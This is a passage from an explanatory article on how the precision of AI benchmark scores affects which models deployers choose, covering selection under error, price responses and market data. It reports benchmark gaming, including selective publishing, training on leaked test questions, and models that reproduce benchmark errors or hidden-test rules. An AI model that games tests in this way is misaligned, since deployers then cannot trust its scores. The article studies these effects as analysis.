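When luck is normally distributed, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. When it follows a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, in which extreme values are far more common, the share rises at first and then falls back towards 50%. By then, only firms with extremely high performance survive, and a difference of 1 in skill hardly affects a firm's chance of reaching that level.

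Under the tail formula for this distribution, stricter selection lowers the share of skilled firms among those selected, while more precise measurement raises it slightly. Of the firms that perform above 1, 67% are skilled, compared with only 53% of those that perform above 10. If luck were half as large and the same number of firms passed the higher bar, the skilled share would rise from 53% to 55%.

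Denrell and colleagues prove that the skilled share returns to its starting point if and only if luck is "long-tailed", meaning that a result above a very high level is almost certain to be above a slightly higher one. The decline also requires luck to persist and the bar to keep rising. If each firm draws new luck every period, the skilled share rises whatever the distribution of luck, because survivors have passed many separate tests. The share never declines if firms need only clear a fixed level of performance.

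Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reach a similar conclusion about tails in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper on AI training. They prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of what passes returns to the overall average as the cutoff rises. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

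It also matters whether the error is independent of the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which the error depends on the true value, and the true value is lowest where the measure is highest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect with normal errors, but a possible negative correlation with power-law errors.

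### Does benchmark error have these shapes?

If a benchmark's questions are independent draws from a large pool, sampling error does not break the monotone likelihood ratio property. The property holds exactly, even though scores are bounded and not normal, because turning one wrong answer into a right one always shifts the odds towards a higher true success rate. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes a benchmark score as an average over sampled questions and sampled answers, and averages of many independent marks do not have long tails.

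This restores Blackwell's guarantee for many deployers that simply take the top score. If models with higher error-free scores are better on average, and the deployer knows nothing else about the candidates, the top scorer also has the highest expected quality. Taking the top score then maximises expected quality, so adding questions from the same pool cannot lower the expected quality of the chosen model. The same holds for a deployer that approves a fixed share of models.

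Systematic error is more likely to cause trouble, because it persists when a tester adds questions and can be large for a few models. Suppose 2% of models have seen the test questions in training and gain 15 points. As before, quality has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. With no random error, models that score 70 have an average quality of 68.7, but models that score 75 average only 65.3, because most of them have seen the questions. Raising the cutoff from 70 to 75 lowers the average quality of the approved models from 67.4 to 65.4.

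In this example, precision can do harm too, as the table shows.

| Models approved | Average quality, 100 questions | Average quality, no random error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 65.7 | 67.6 |
| Top 1% | 66.6 | 65.5 |

Random error lets some good models that haven't seen the benchmark questions into the top 1% by luck. Without that error, the top 1% consists mostly of models that have seen them. A deployer choosing among ten models would probably still benefit from more precise scores, but one that picks the top scorer from hundreds might not.

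There is little direct evidence about the tails of systematic error. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and resemble the judges used in some benchmarks. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave scores to 16,000 texts generated by a Llama model, and the distribution looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed error. But this evidence concerns differences between texts, while a deployer needs to know how errors vary between models, and a few models with unusually large errors would be enough to make the top of a ranking unreliable. Retesting the top models on newly written questions would expose any that had scored well only because they had seen the old ones, whereas a longer test drawn from the same pool would not.

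## What changes when developers and sellers react to sharper scores?

So far, a more precise score has changed which model a deployer chooses but not the models themselves or their prices. Blackwell's guarantee no longer applies if developers tune their models for a benchmark, or if sellers raise prices when a score puts their model ahead. Even a deployer that interprets every score correctly can then get a lower payoff. In the cost and availability models, by contrast, the deployer's payoff rose even when quality fell.

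### Effort aimed at the test

Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, study a principal who decides whether to approve an agent, as a university does with an applicant. In the benchmark case, the principal is a deployer, the agent is a developer, and approval means adopting the developer's model. Effort is work that raises the model's score without making it better at the deployer's task.

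The developer knows its model's quality q, but the deployer does not. The developer chooses an amount of effort e, which costs it e/q, so raising the score is cheaper for a better model. Adoption is worth 1 to the developer. The deployer sees only

s = e + ε/ρ,

where ε is random noise and ρ is precision. It gains from adopting models above a certain quality and loses from adopting any others. Without a score, it would adopt none.

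The deployer adopts every model that scores above some standard. Extra effort helps a developer most when it lifts a score past that standard, and hardly helps when the score stays far below it. A developer therefore either makes no effort or makes enough to clear the standard even with some bad luck. If precision is too low, no developer makes an effort and the deployer adopts nothing. This can still happen at higher precision, but a second outcome also becomes possible, in which the developers of all the good models and some of the bad ones make the effort. Si and Zhou focus on this second outcome.

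More precision helps the deployer directly, because fewer models pass by luck when their developers made no effort and fewer fail by bad luck when their developers did. But precision also makes effort less risky, so developers of weaker models start making it. Once precision is high, luck decides few cases, and reducing it further gains the deployer little. Each developer that starts to make the effort, however, moves its model from almost certain rejection to almost certain adoption. The deployer would rather reject all of these additional models, so its payoff falls.

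In one of Si and Zhou's examples, quality q is spread evenly between 5 and 15, and the deployer gains q − 11 from each model it adopts. The table below shows the solutions to their equations for this example when errors follow a double exponential distribution. The last column applies if the deployer can commit to a standard in advance.

| Standard deviation of error | Lowest quality that makes the effort | Share adopted | Average quality of adopted models | Payoff | Payoff with commitment |
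|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 11.0 | 37% | 12.2 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 3.6 | 9.8 | 45% | 12.0 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 2.5 | 8.5 | 56% | 11.7 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 1.4 | 7.9 | 65% | 11.5 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Approaching 0 | 7.8 | 72% | 11.4 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

As scores become more precise, the average quality of adopted models falls throughout. The deployer's payoff rises at first, because luck causes fewer mistakes, and then falls as more bad models get through. When scores are almost perfect, the deployer would have rejected about 45% of the models it adopts had it known their quality. Developers have little reason to complain, since Si and Zhou show that when precision is already high, increasing it raises the approval rate and, for common kinds of noise, the average agent's payoff.

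### Committing to a standard

Suppose scores contain no error and the deployer announces that it will adopt only models that score at least 11. Reaching that score costs a developer 11/q, which is worthwhile only if q is at least 11. So only good models pass, and the deployer gets 0.80, the highest possible payoff.

Unless the deployer makes a binding promise to keep the standard at 11, even a little noise in the scores undermines it. If only good models make the effort, a score just below 11 probably comes from a good model that had bad luck, so the deployer would want to accept it. Developers expect this, and weaker models can reach the lower standard. The standard keeps falling until the deployer neither gains nor loses on average by accepting a model with a borderline score, which in the example happens at about 7.8.

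Si and Zhou prove that if the deployer can commit to a standard, more precision always raises its payoff. The deployer sets the standard high enough that the effort is worthwhile only for developers with good models, so any developers that extra precision draws in have good models too. Committing to a less precise test also helps, but less. That commitment works only if developers can see which test the deployer uses, because a deployer that chooses privately will always pick the most precise test.

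Competition can remove the need to commit to a selection rule in advance. If two agents compete for one position, the principal does best to pick the one with the higher score, whether it chooses this rule before or after seeing the scores. As the noise disappears, the better agent always wins. The pitfall therefore matters more for a company that approves every model good enough for its staff to use than for one that picks a single winner. The first kind of company could protect itself by publishing a minimum score and making no exceptions.

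The pitfall also depends on the all-or-nothing reward. Si and Zhou describe a case without it, in which an agent's reward is the market's estimate of its quality, minus ½(e − q)² for the cost of distorting its score. Every agent then inflates its score by the same amount,

k = ω²/(ω² + 1/ρ²),

where ω² is the variance of quality and 1/ρ² is the variance of the error. More precision raises k, but the market knows k and subtracts it, so its estimates become more accurate. AI developers may be closer to this case if they sell to many deployers with different standards, because each extra point then wins a few more customers. A benchmark that one large buyer or regulator uses as a pass mark is closer to the original model.

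### How developers respond to benchmarks

Developers have good reason to care about scores because companies use coding benchmarks to decide which tools to buy, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). Plenty of evidence shows that some developers raise their scores without improving their models, though the effect of more precise scores depends on the method they use.

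Developers can raise their scores by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The site let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" because the team used different models for different benchmarks. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than developers reported.

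More precision reduces some of this inflation. If a developer tests ten identical versions and publishes the best result, the score is too high by about 1.54 standard errors on average. Halving the standard error halves the inflation. Precision does not help in the same way when a developer uses a different model for each benchmark, because each score may be accurate for the model that produced it.

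Other methods involve training. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open speech-recognition models in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*. The highest-scoring models often reproduced errors in a benchmark's reference transcripts, even where the audio contradicted them. They mostly transcribed other recordings faithfully, so the behaviour raised their scores without making them better or worse at ordinary transcription. This closely resembles the effort in Si and Zhou's model. The researchers work for Hume AI, a voice AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

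*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes tuning a model for a kind of test from training it on the actual questions. The paper repeats a comparison by Lo and Lo, who had made small changes to 89 coding tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate was 13.3 percentage points lower on the changed tasks than on the originals, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's was 15.8 points lower. On 14% of the tasks in another benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output also included rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions, compared with less than 2% for its predecessor.

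The same study looked for leaked questions in four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of the problems in the HumanEval coding test and their reference solutions. Its average score was the highest of the four, at 85.2, but fell to the lowest, at 68.6, when the researchers marked every leaked question wrong. That adjustment is harsh, because the model could probably have solved some of those questions without the leak. Two of the other models lost less than 1.5 points each.

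Models can also be exposed to test questions by accident. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some of the benchmark's problems or solutions. The problems come from public code that many developers use for training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. According to OpenAI, leading models' pass rates on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months. That gain could reflect real progress, tuning or both.

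Not every study finds industry-wide tuning to benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated abilities on nine benchmarks that developers were thought to optimise for and ten that they were not, and found no statistically significant difference (average p-value 0.22). A comparison of so few benchmarks could easily miss tuning by a handful of developers.

Even the clearest cases of tuning don't show that more precise scores caused it. To test Si and Zhou's argument, researchers would have to find a benchmark that became more precise and check whether the developers of weaker models then worked harder to score well on it. They would also have to separate wasted effort from useful effort, since training on coding problems may make a model better at coding.

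### Designing benchmarks for developers who respond

If effort makes models better, a benchmark's designer may want to encourage it. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model a designer who decides how much weight each question gets in the total score. A developer then chooses how to improve its model, given the cost of each kind of training and its own dislike of risk. For a single skill, the best weight is

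v = xw/(x + rσ²),

where w is the skill's value to society, x is how cheaply developers can improve it, r is the developer's aversion to risk, and σ² is the variance of the noise. If w, x, r and σ² are all 1, the best weight is 1/2. If the variance falls to 1/4, the weight rises to 0.8, and the developer works harder on the skill.

Precision always helps here if the designer values the skill correctly, because effort improves something society wants and the reward rises steadily with the score, so there is no pass mark to attract weak models. But in the same equations, precision can do harm when the designer values the skill incorrectly. Suppose a skill is worth 1 and the designer believes it is worth 3. With a noise variance of 1, the designer sets a weight of 1.5, and the net loss to society is 0.75. With no noise, the weight rises to 3 and the loss doubles to 1.5.

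Haupt and colleagues used their framework to audit OLMES, a collection of standard language-model tests. They measured social value using Shao and colleagues' survey of 1,500 workers about which work activities they wanted AI to take over or assist with. Few OLMES questions were closely related to those activities, and the mathematics questions were especially unrelated. The cheapest way to improve was fine-tuning on example answers for about half of the questions, reinforcement learning for a third, and more pretraining for 14%. Giving every question equal weight could therefore push developers towards fine-tuning. The estimates come from small research models, and workers' wishes are only one measure of a benchmark's value, so the audit is better evidence that equal weights are arbitrary than that any particular weights are right.

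Another possible response to tuning is to keep the test secret. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks over 40 monthly rounds. Each model had six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and safety. The study measured the gap between a model's score on each benchmark and how well it served the customers whose needs were closest to that benchmark. The developers, regulator and funders were played by language models in one set of runs and followed fixed rules in another.

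In the runs with language models, making all the benchmarks private shrank the gap on ten of the 13 but widened it on the other three. The private versions weighted the six abilities slightly differently, which sometimes rewarded models for the wrong strengths. For example, the private version of a clinical benchmark that mainly tested knowledge gave more credit for reasoning. Developers had already invested heavily in reasoning, so scores rose even though the models served customers no better.

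In the rule-based runs, the change in marking explained at least 93% of the effect, while changes in the models explained very little. The simulation is therefore mostly about validity, or whether a test measures the right abilities. A private test can still measure the wrong ones, even if it stops developers from learning its questions. Dave and colleagues chose the weights themselves and present the simulation as a source of hypotheses about real markets.

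### When clearer rankings raise prices

Sellers can react to scores by changing their prices, without changing their models. *Designing Vertical Differentiation with Information* (Carnehl, Sobolev and colleagues, 2026) studies two sellers whose products differ in quality. At first, neither the sellers nor the buyers know which product is better. A third party publishes evidence about quality, the sellers set prices, and each buyer chooses one product. Buyers agree about quality but differ in how much they will pay for it. In the paper's basic model, production costs nothing and everyone has to buy.

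If the products seem equally good, each seller has to undercut the other, and prices fall to zero. Evidence that one is better lets its seller charge more to buyers who care most about quality. The other seller then faces less pressure to cut its price, so both prices rise in proportion to the expected difference in quality.

Suppose one of two AI models has a quality of 90 and the other 80, and each is equally likely to be the better one. A buyer's payoff is tq − p, where q is the model's quality, p is its price, and t is the buyer's taste for quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across buyers.

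| Information | Price of better model | Price of other model | Average quality bought | Average buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 85.0 | 42.5 |
| Perfect ranking | 6.7 | 3.3 | 86.7 | 38.9 |

With the ranking, buyers who value quality most get the better model, which raises the average value buyers get from the models by 1.9. But sellers collect 5.6 more per buyer, so buyers are worse off on average. Carnehl and colleagues prove that, in the basic model, buyers do best if the evidence never reverses the ranking people already expected. A benchmark that only confirms the favourite's lead leaves average prices and buyers' average payoff unchanged, while one that sometimes puts the other model ahead makes buyers worse off.

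In this example, higher prices do not make buyers more likely to choose the worse model. Two thirds of buyers choose whichever model ranks higher, however large the gap. If buyers can also choose neither model, about 4% do so when the ranking is perfect, and the average quality of the models the others buy is still 86.7.

Buyers can move down if the sellers' costs differ. With the same evenly spread tastes, and as long as both models have customers, the equations imply that the share buying the better model is

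2/3 − d/(3Δ),

where d is how much more the better model costs to run and Δ is the expected difference in quality. If the better model costs 2 less to run and Δ rises from 5 to 10, its share falls from 80% to 73%, because its seller uses the clearer lead to raise its price. If it costs 2 more to run, its share rises from 53% to 60%. Since better AI models usually cost more to run, this price response would more often move buyers up than down.

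The result may not carry over to AI markets, because a deployer can often choose among many sellers and the public ranking may not reflect performance on its own task. Developers also probably know something about how their models compare before a benchmark appears. A deployer that runs a private test avoids the problem, because sellers who don't see the results can't raise their prices in response.

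### Contests and hidden ability

A more accurate ranking can also reduce effort. *The Limits of Meritocracy* (Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy, 2018) studies contests with a fixed number of prizes for the best performers. When contestants are equally able and each extra unit of work is harder than the last, too much accuracy makes competition so intense that some give up. The others work harder, but total effort still falls. When abilities differ greatly, an accurate ranking discourages weak contestants and lets strong ones work less.

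Sharper scores could lower the quality of AI models by leading some developers to give up, but only if developers compete mainly for a few top places and their effort improves real performance. A race to lead one prestigious benchmark might meet these conditions. But a developer outside the top places can still win customers with a lower price or a model that suits a particular task, so it has less reason to give up. If its effort went only into raising scores, as in Si and Zhou's model, giving up would reduce wasted work without making its AI model any worse.

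In Feng, Wang and colleagues' *Ignorance Is Bliss* (2023), noisier information attracts better managers. A firm hires at random from those willing to take a job, then receives a signal about whether the manager's project will succeed. If the signal is precise, the firm is willing to back even a weak manager's project when the signal is good. Weak managers know this and apply, which lowers the applicants' average ability. More precision reduces the firm's value when its information is poor but raises it when its information is already good. In Si and Zhou's model, by contrast, the harm comes at high precision.

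The equivalent for AI would be a deployer that picks a supplier while knowing little about its quality, then runs a pilot to decide whether to continue. Developers would need to know more than the deployer about how their models would perform, and to earn money only if the project went ahead and succeeded. The deployer would also need to be unable to commit to rejecting weak models after a good pilot. Under these conditions, a more accurate pilot could attract worse offers. A public benchmark would not have this effect, because the deployer sees its scores before choosing a supplier.

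## How closely do AI scores track price and access, and how do buyers respond?

In the cost model, a more precise score can lower the quality of the chosen model only if expensive models are better on average and the value the deployer places on savings falls within a certain range. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how much scores rise with price. Purchasing records are weaker evidence of how much buyers value savings, because they rarely show what buyers knew or wanted.

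### Scores and listed prices

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, prompted 20 models to list everything they could about each of 500 topics, then checked the answers against Wikipedia and other web pages. Their main measure, F1, combines the share of a model's statements that the sources supported with the share of the sources' facts that appeared in the model's answers. They compared F1 with each model's output-token price in September and October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models.

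F1 had a correlation of 0.69 with the logarithm of price, so price accounts for about 48% of the variance in scores. The correlation was 0.67 among the ten open models, which anyone can download and run, and 0.60 among the ten closed ones, where it was not statistically significant. Random error explains little of the remaining variance, because a model's score varied by only about 0.01 between runs, while scores across models ranged from 0.09 to 0.45. Some cheap models really did do better than expensive ones on this test. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.34 at $0.42 per million output tokens, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.21 at $5.

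Prices track scores much less closely in a larger sample. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the input-token prices of 152 models in December 2025 with their scores on an index that combines eight benchmarks. The score alone explained 10% of the variance in the logarithm of price (a correlation of about 0.32). A model that scored 10 points higher cost about 48% more on average, but at almost any score, prices differed by up to a factor of 100.

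Much of that spread is between open and closed models. Demirer and colleagues estimate that an open model costs about 90% less than a closed one with the same score. Many companies can host an open model and compete on price, but only the developer and its partners can offer a closed one. The regression explained 10% of the variance at first, and 42% after adding whether a model was open or closed and two technical features.

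Differences in model age probably also weaken the link between price and score. Closed models usually keep their launch price, so an old one can stay expensive after cheaper models overtake it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year between April 2024 and November 2025. Price may therefore be a better guide to quality for a deployer that considers only recent models than for one that considers a whole catalogue.

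Gundlach and colleagues also look at the models that remain after removing any that cost more and score lower than another. Open models make up much of the cheap and mid-priced part of this list, and closed models hold most of the top scores. Score and cost necessarily rise together on such a list, but a deployer can't make the list without knowing the scores. The looser relation between price and score across all the models a deployer might buy is a better measure of how much it could learn from price alone.

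In the cost model, price must explain at least half of the variance before perfect scores can leave a deployer with a worse AI model than no scores would. In the figures from *Beyond Questions*, price explains slightly less than half. The comparison is rough because the cost model assumes that quality rises linearly with cost. In both studies, the relation is closer to logarithmic. Each doubling of price goes with a similar gain in score, so an extra cent buys less quality among expensive models.

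### Cost per task

A model with a lower listed price can cost more to use if it uses more tokens. In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) had 13 models write code in seven languages and recorded the cost of each correct solution. The table shows results for six of the models on the harder of two problem sets, which has ten demanding programs in each language.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per correct program | Cost per correct program | Share correct |
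|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1.32 | 42,035 | 5.6¢ | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | $2.25 | 161,627 | 36.4¢ | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | 1,760 | 1.9¢ | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | 2,286 | 4.9¢ | 97% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $25 | 1,458 | 3.9¢ | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $50 | 3,839 | 20.0¢ | 97% |

GLM-5.3 Flash costs less than a tenth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra, but each correct program it wrote cost more than nine times as much. It wrote far more tokens per attempt, and most of its attempts failed.

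Across all 13 models, the share of correct programs has a rank correlation of about 0.70 with the listed output price but only 0.36 with the actual cost per attempt. On the other set, 99 shorter problems from the practice site LeetCode, the two correlations are closer, at about 0.58 and 0.54. So on long tasks, a deployer that uses listed prices to predict quality may find that quality is much less closely related to what it actually pays. With only 13 models, these correlations are imprecise.

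Rua and colleagues mainly studied how fast the correct code ran. On the LeetCode problems, speed was not significantly related to a model's cost. On the harder programs, models that cost more per attempt wrote faster code, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Without the four cheapest models, the correlation fell to 0.53 and was no longer significant. Paying more helped buyers avoid the slowest code but did not reliably get them the fastest.

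The 90% discount on open models is also measured per token. *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese finance exams, found that open models tend to write far longer outputs than closed ones, so the discount per task is probably smaller.

Even for a single model, cost depends on how much reasoning the deployer asks for. In *Beyond Questions*, raising Claude Opus 4.6 from low to high reasoning effort increased its F1 from 0.29 to 0.44 with no change in the listed price. The same setting changed F1 by at most 0.03 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold each year, even though prices per token generally fell, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

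### What buyers choose

Most buyers do not use the highest-scoring model. Demirer and colleagues ranked OpenRouter's traffic by the model's benchmark score. In December 2025, the median token came from a model that scored about 0.44 on the index, and 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. The best model available then scored above 0.7. The models used for programming averaged 0.51, and those used for translation averaged 0.32.

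Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra ability of leading models is often not worth the price. That is plausible for translation, where users paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens. But users with legal tasks paid only $0.16, even though mistakes in legal work can be expensive. Cheap models may do those legal tasks well, or a few heavy users with simple tasks may dominate the average, which is weighted by tokens.

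Buyers used much of the fall in prices to get better models. During 2025, the median score rose from 0.30 to 0.44, while the average price paid for input tokens stayed close to $1 per million. A passage quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger* interprets the rise in scores as firms upgrading to more capable models as prices fall. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026), a version of the study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, describes the same market.

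Many firms choose one model for nearly everything, as the deployers in the earlier examples do. In data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, slightly more than half of firms used a single model in a given month in mid-2025, down from more than three quarters two years earlier. Most firms that used several sent over 90% of their tokens to one. These figures probably overstate the concentration, because Azure sold mainly OpenAI's closed models at the time. A firm that used one model on Azure and bought Anthropic's models elsewhere would appear to use only one.

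New releases often replace older models from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models barely changed. Many customers may therefore choose between versions from a developer they already use instead of comparing the whole market by score.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) provides stronger evidence that buyers do not choose on price and score alone. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. They cost roughly six times as much as open models, which scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science. Customers often used a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and higher-scoring. Nagle and Yue estimate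 that switching in those cases would have cut average prices by more than 70%.

Their estimate leaves out the cost of switching. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* (Eastwood), an article from MIT's business school, Nagle says companies build systems around a closed model and cannot easily replace it. He also mentions legitimate concerns about reliability, regulation and security, and a mistaken belief that using an open model makes private data public. The price comparisons also use input tokens, so some open models that seem cheaper may cost more per task.

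Buyers' habits have changed since then. Quartz (2026) reported in July that US companies on OpenRouter had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since early February, with a peak of 46%. The share was 4.5% in the first half of 2025. An OpenRouter analyst said open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. Either existing customers switched, or new customers who cared more about saving money joined the site.

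OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Nagle and Yue put its share at just under 1%, and a later study, *AI Premium*, puts it at about 2% of the tokens used worldwide each month. Its customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably more sensitive to price and scores than most buyers.

### What the choices reveal about the cost weight

If a deployer knows the quality and cost of two models, its choice between them limits what its cost weight, λ, can be. On the harder programs in *PerfArena*, for example, GPT-6 Astra got 100% right at 3.9 cents per attempt, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 97.1% right at 1.9 cents. A software company that chooses Astra over Sonnet for similar programs pays about 70 cents for each mistake it avoids. A mistake must therefore cost the company at least that much if it chooses Astra, and less if it chooses Sonnet.

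That inference fails if the company doesn't take the scores at face value. Astra solved 70 programs and Sonnet solved 68, so the company might attribute the difference to luck. It would then choose Sonnet however much a mistake cost. Buying a cheaper, lower-scoring model can mean either that λ is high or that the buyer thinks the score reveals little about how well the model will do the buyer's task. Token counts can't distinguish these explanations because they don't show which benchmarks a buyer read or how well the chosen model did the work.

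Buyers occasionally record why they chose a model. *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (2026) tested five models that generate questions for extracting information from text. GPT-5.2 scored 76.1 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 74.9, but the team chose the open model because it was more than 40 times cheaper per token and could run on their own computers with private data. They gave up 1.2 points for a saving of about 97% and some extra privacy, though this doesn't show how many more points they would have given up.

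If score and price measure quality and cost correctly, no positive value of λ can explain why buyers choose a closed model over a cheaper open one that scores higher. The buyers must care about something else, distrust the score or not know about the open model. If they don't look at scores, a more precise benchmark won't change what they buy.

Price elasticities do not measure λ either. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a company hosting an open model cuts its price by 1%, its traffic rises by about 1.1%. They compare companies that host the same model, so quality is nearly constant. The estimate therefore measures how customers respond to a cheaper supplier of that model, not how much quality they would give up for a lower price.

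The estimate is also limited to open models and short-run changes, and a host may change its price because demand has changed. OpenRouter's software automatically sends many requests to cheaper hosts, so part of the response may reflect the software's rules rather than customers' decisions. Demirer and colleagues expect demand across the whole market to respond less than demand for any one host, because much of a host's extra traffic comes from its competitors.

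The stable average price is harder to interpret than it looks. It could mean that deployers have fixed budgets, which would protect them from a quality reversal. But deployers with a fixed λ could produce the same pattern. If quality rises with the logarithm of cost, so that

q = a + b log c,

then q − λc is highest when c = b/λ. General progress in AI raises a, the quality available at any given cost. If b stays the same, a deployer with a fixed λ keeps spending b/λ and gets a better model each year. Its spending looks just like a fixed budget, although a more precise score could still lead it to a cheaper and worse model. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to see whether deployers spend less when they learn that a cheap model is nearly as good as an expensive one.

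### Who can use the strongest models?

For a short time in 2026, one of the most capable models was also one of the hardest to get. In April, Anthropic gave only a few organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had decided that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release. Less than three months later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5 as identical to the restricted Claude Mythos 5 except for limits on what users can do.

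The public version was also cheaper. Quartz (2026) reported that Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic has kept separate public and restricted versions in later releases. In September, it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In November, it did much the same with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which again share one underlying model, and cut Fable's price by a fifth.

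Fable and Mythos are the same model, so their difference in access has almost nothing to do with how well they do ordinary work. A retailer that cannot get Mythos 5.2 should lose very little by using Fable 5.2 to answer questions about refunds.

Fable's safeguards sometimes block harmless requests, which may make it less useful to a deployer. When Fable 5 came out, the safeguards passed requests on some topics to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* quotes Anthropic as saying that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. If Opus handled 5% of a retailer's requests and its resolution rate on them was 10 percentage points lower than Fable's, the retailer's overall rate would fall by half a percentage point. The safeguards might affect most of a security company's work, in which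 case Fable's scores on general benchmarks would be a poor guide to the performance the company would get.

Capacity has also limited access to new models. Anthropic expected high demand for Fable 5 and planned to introduce it to subscribers in stages. Subscribers could try it until 22 June, then had to buy usage credits. A deployer willing to pay per token could therefore avoid some of the limits, so the obstacle is partly cost.

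Open models give deployers more alternatives when a supplier is slow or unavailable. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues found 14 open models on OpenRouter that each had at least ten suppliers, while most closed models had only one. Closed models usually have the highest scores, so the top-scoring models tend to be harder to replace during an outage. Having many suppliers doesn't guarantee good service, though. In about 14% of the study's observations of open models, a supplier took more than five times as long to start answering as the fastest supplier of the same model.

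Some organisations avoid models from Chinese developers because of security or regulatory concerns, which rules out many of the cheapest models but few of the most expensive. Cloud companies may charge different prices for the same model in different regions.

Developers sometimes let the public test unreleased models under other names, as OpenAI did when it offered GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter as "Optimus Alpha". But if a developer keeps a model for its own staff, deployers cannot buy it, so a higher score for that model does not affect the quality of what they buy.

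For most deployers in late 2026, higher-scoring models are only slightly harder to get, and price is a larger obstacle than access. Cybersecurity and biology are exceptions, because developers restrict models in these fields when the models are good at the tasks deployers need. A security company can reasonably take the restrictions on Mythos as a sign of quality, just as the employer in the hiring model infers that a busy candidate is good.

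## Does choosing models by benchmark show the reversal in practice?

No published study appears to have tested directly for a quality reversal. Such a test would vary the precision of a benchmark, let deployers weigh its scores against cost or access, and measure how well their chosen models did the work. Some experiments vary the amount of evidence but ignore cost, and others vary the weight given to cost but keep the evidence the same. A rough estimate from data on prices and scores suggests that lengthening an ordinary benchmark would rarely cause a reversal.

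### The nearest experiments

In *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026) studied how many questions a tester must mark to find the best of a group of models. They used stored answers from 156 models on 23 datasets, covering tasks such as mathematics, summarising and translation. In each of 1,000 trials per dataset, they drew a pool of 200 to 1,000 questions, marked them one at a time, and after each one picked the model with the highest average so far. Their method, which starts with the questions that best separate the leading models, found the best model with 15% to 82% fewer marked questions than the strongest alternative method.

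Extra marks did not always improve the choice. On Hindi-to-English translation, one alternative method at first did worse with more marks. The 95th percentile of its shortfall rose from 0.59% to 1.25%, then fell to 0.10%. The study did not consider cost, so cost can't be the reason. The method marks the questions on which models disagree most and then judges models by their plain average, so it was probably relying on an untypical set of questions. A deployer that allowed for this could not have lost expected quality by seeing more marks, because quality was its only goal.

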